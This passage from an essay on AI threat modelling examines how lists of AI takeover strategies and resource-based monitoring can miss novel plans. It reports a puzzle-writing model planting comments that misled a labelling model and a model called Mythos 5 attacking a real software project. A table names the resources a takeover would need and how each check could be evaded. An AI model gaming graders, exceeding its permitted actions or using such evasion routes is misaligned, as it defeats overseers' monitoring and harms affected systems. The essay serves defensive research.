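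In an early version, the evaluator was a classifier that estimated the probability that an answer was unsafe. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search began to find strange messages that misled both the classifier and the model under test. The classifier labelled harmless answers as unsafe, so the program filled the grid with messages that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compared answers with one another instead of scoring them separately, which was harder to fool.

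A full grid therefore isn't proof of good coverage. Dharna and colleagues describe a clearer case in ACES, a system that used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. In one experiment, the first model added comments to simple puzzles saying they required advanced skills. The second model relied on those comments for its labels, so the collection appeared to cover a wide range of skills when it didn't. Hiding the comments from the labelling model solved the problem.

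A search for a misaligned AI's strategies would face the same difficulty, but it would be harder to notice. People can read a chatbot's answer and see that it is harmless, but they may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar plan to gain influence over a company would work. The grid's designers also choose the kinds of harm and styles of approach it covers. The search can find new instances and techniques within those categories, but the grid has no square for a strategy that fits none of them.

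### What any strategy would need

Defenders can also try to limit an AI without knowing its plan. If every plan for a large-scale takeover requires the same resource, controlling that resource interferes with all of them, including ones nobody has imagined.

| Requirement | Why a plan might need it | What defenders could watch | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The AI has to run somewhere | Unexplained work in data centres | The AI uses computers it already has for its job |
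| Energy | Computers and machines run on it | Large new demands for electricity | The demand is spread over many places |
| Money | It buys equipment and services | Large or unusual payments | The plan is cheap, or supporters pay |
| Physical access | Someone or something has to act | Control of laboratories, robots and weapons | People with access act for the AI |
| Human help | People still do many essential jobs | Recruitment and unusual orders | Helpers don't know what they are helping with, or machines replace them |

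Monitoring what every possible strategy requires can work well, but it can also fail, as nuclear inspections show. Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whatever its design, so the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks those materials instead of trying to list all possible bombs. But before the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors in Iraq mostly checked the sites and materials that the government had declared. Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere, using a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Many experts knew which materials a bomb required but assumed that no country would again use such an inefficient method to produce them.

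The main objection to this approach is that people also infer requirements from the strategies they know. Before September 2001, American airlines taught crews to cooperate with hijackers because they assumed hijackers needed to land the plane and negotiate. Airport security focused on guns and bombs but allowed small knives. Both policies made sense for the hijackings of earlier decades, but neither stopped attackers who wanted to crash the planes. A planner who lists soldiers as a requirement for seizing power could make the same mistake if machines can do the soldiers' work.

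Planners can reduce this problem by asking why each requirement holds. An AI needs energy because of physics, so no strategy will remove that need. It needs advanced chips because of current technology, and better software could reduce how many it needs. It needs human helpers because of how people have organised armies, offices and factories, and people are already changing that by replacing workers with AI. Planners can rely on the need for energy indefinitely, but they should regularly check whether an AI still needs the chips and helpers.

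The most secure requirements are often the least useful to monitor, because honest users have them too. Suppose companies make a million large purchases of computing power in a year, and one is part of a dangerous plan. A monitor that wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest purchases would still produce about 10,000 false alarms. Investigators would need another sign to narrow the search, and they would probably choose it based on what they know about past plots.

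Resource limits also do little to stop plans that need few resources. The OpenAI model that found 948 flaws in Linux built each of its exploits for about $1,280, too little to be caught by a check on large payments. Mythos 5 used the computers and internet access its testers had given it to attack a real software project. Bounding strategies by what they require therefore works best against plans that need a lot of something scarce, such as running thousands of copies of a large model, and protects much less against small actions with large consequences.

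### Freezing a list and counting the misses

Researchers could measure how well a list covers new strategies by testing an old edition against what happened next. They would:

1. choose a list of threats and freeze it at a past date, along with written rules for deciding what counts as a match
2. collect later incidents from sources that did not use the list to find them
3. have at least two people classify each incident independently, with "no match" as an option
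4. record whether the list contained the incident's function, its method and its technique
5. count the misses at each level, and measure how much harm they caused

Suppose researchers freeze a list at the start of 2024 and collect 200 incidents from the next two years. These numbers are invented:

| Level | Incidents the list missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 0 | 0% |
| Method | 6 | 3% |
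| Technique | 58 | 29% |
| Instance | 200 | 100% |

The last row is always 100 percent, because every instance is new. The zero in the first row doesn't prove that the list is complete, because with no misses in 200 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

The 3 percent miss rate in the second row could hide two problems. If the six missed incidents caused 40 percent of the damage, the list covered only 60 percent of the harm, despite covering 97 percent of the incidents. The misses might also be concentrated in the cases that matter most here, those in which the AI acted without being asked. Suppose there were 20 such incidents and the list missed four, or 20 percent, while it missed only two of the 180 incidents that people directed, or about 1 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for unprompted behaviour could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent,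 but it would probably be much higher than the 3 percent average.

The test would also show whether past cases were a good guide to later ones. Researchers could calculate the Good-Turing estimate from the cases before 2024 and compare it with the share of later cases that the list missed. If the estimate was 1 percent and the list missed 3 percent, attackers may have changed their behaviour, though with 200 cases the difference could be partly chance.

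The test can't count undetected incidents, which may involve the least familiar methods. The matching rules also need to be strict, since a category such as "deception" would cover nearly anything. Researchers could mix in older cases and remove the dates so that the people classifying the incidents don't know which ones happened after the freeze.

Some existing work comes close to this test. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts found a match in ATT&CK for every recorded action, but ATT&CK's editors kept updating the catalogue, and the study did not test how well an older edition would have done. ATT&CK clearly missed one whole function, sabotage. The catalogue still had no category for it in 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks disrupted organisations around the world.

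Jackson and colleagues include methods for assessing coverage among the research the field still needs. Researchers could get the first results without waiting years, because MITRE keeps old editions of ATT&CK online. They could compare several of these editions with the incidents of the two years after each, and see whether the share of misses has risen since attackers began to use AI.
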